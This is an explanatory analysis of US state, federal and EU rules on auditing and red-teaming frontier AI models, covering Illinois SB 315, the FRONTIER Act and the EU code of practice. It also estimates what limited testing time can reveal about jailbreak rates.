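US states have focused on documentation and checks on it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois's SB 315 the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

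According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, the auditors check whether the company follows its own published safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. They don't have to attack the model. If a company promises in its framework to do 100 hours of red-teaming before each release, an auditor can confirm that it did. The law doesn't appear to give the auditor a figure for judging whether 100 hours is enough, although a very weak programme might count as a material gap.

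| Rule | What it requires | How often | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Evaluations by the company and outsiders, with safeguards tested under attack | Before release, then at least every six months for top models, with exceptions | The developer supplies the resources |
| Illinois SB 315 | An outside audit of whether the company follows its framework | Every year | The developer hires the auditor |
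| New York RAISE Act | A published framework and reports | No outside audit | Developers pay towards running the scheme |
| California SB 53 | A published framework and reports | No outside audit | No outside audit to pay for |

The New York and California entries draw on Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), which interprets the Illinois law as a move from self-reporting towards outside verification. The three state laws share a template, so other states could easily copy the audit requirement.

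Two other California proposals dealt with certifiers and auditors. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and left much of the standard-setting to those bodies. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and addressed their conduct. Neither bill would have set a minimum amount of red-teaming.

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for an independent evaluator, but it is voluntary, so a company could give its evaluator three days with a model, or no access at all, without breaking any law. The accord's main effect so far may be that OpenAI linked its first embedded assessments to it.

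### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill could replace much of this. Representative Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties. It would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Coverage would depend on how much a company spends on AI research and development. Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, expects the bill to cover only a "handful of companies".

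The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, the last action recorded in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes an emergency power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

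Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on those grounds only through this power. In a case like Fable 5's, the government would therefore have to present its evidence soon after acting, and the testers' findings would be properly examined. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. If Congress passed it with weak rules on testing, states could not easily make up for them.

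### Larger tests or minimal compliance

The EU's example of 20 business days leaves limited time for running tests, because it also has to cover designing and fixing them and analysing the results. Five people working eight-hour days over that period would supply 800 person-hours, worth $80,000 at the specialist rate used earlier. Those hours are about a sixth of the estimated 4,720 in Anthropic's two-month bounty.

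Even if the team spent all 800 hours searching for a universal jailbreak and found none, by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as one per 267 hours of similar work. If a team of five found none in four days, or 160 hours, the rate could be as high as one per 53 hours, which is little more than a week's work for one person.

The rules seem more likely to make testing more regular than to expand it. A yearly audit or six-monthly report gives a company a reason to keep staff and records between launches, and a manager can't easily cancel a round of testing that the law calls for. The EU's provisions on free access after release could also bring in testers no company would have hired. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the public summaries as a significant improvement, because some companies had published no safety framework and many had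 left safety evaluations out of their model cards.

Signing the code has not made companies' safeguards equally strong. All four developers on FAR.AI's leaderboard signed the safety chapter, but in July 2026 FAR.AI still found Grok 4.5 far easier to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5. The Commission could not yet enforce the law, so repeating the test in 2027 would be a fairer trial of the rules.

Some red-teamers in China described tests for listed words, which show what minimal compliance could look like. An audit against a company's own framework could also encourage minimal compliance, because vague promises are easier to keep. But such an audit also makes companies keep the promises they do make, and nobody outside could check this before.

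Enforcement of the EU code depends heavily on whether the AI Office has enough people to question what companies send it. The code's chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that slow hiring would send specialists to places like the UK institute. A small office might accept any plausible report with the right headings, whereas one with its own red-teamers could attack the model and compare its results with the company's.

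Each company has to describe in its report to the AI Office the access and other resources it gave to internal and external testers, or have the external testers tell the office directly. The public has lacked this information in almost every case so far, and it will get only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. If the office published the days and person-hours spent on each evaluation, outsiders could see how much time companies consider "adequate".
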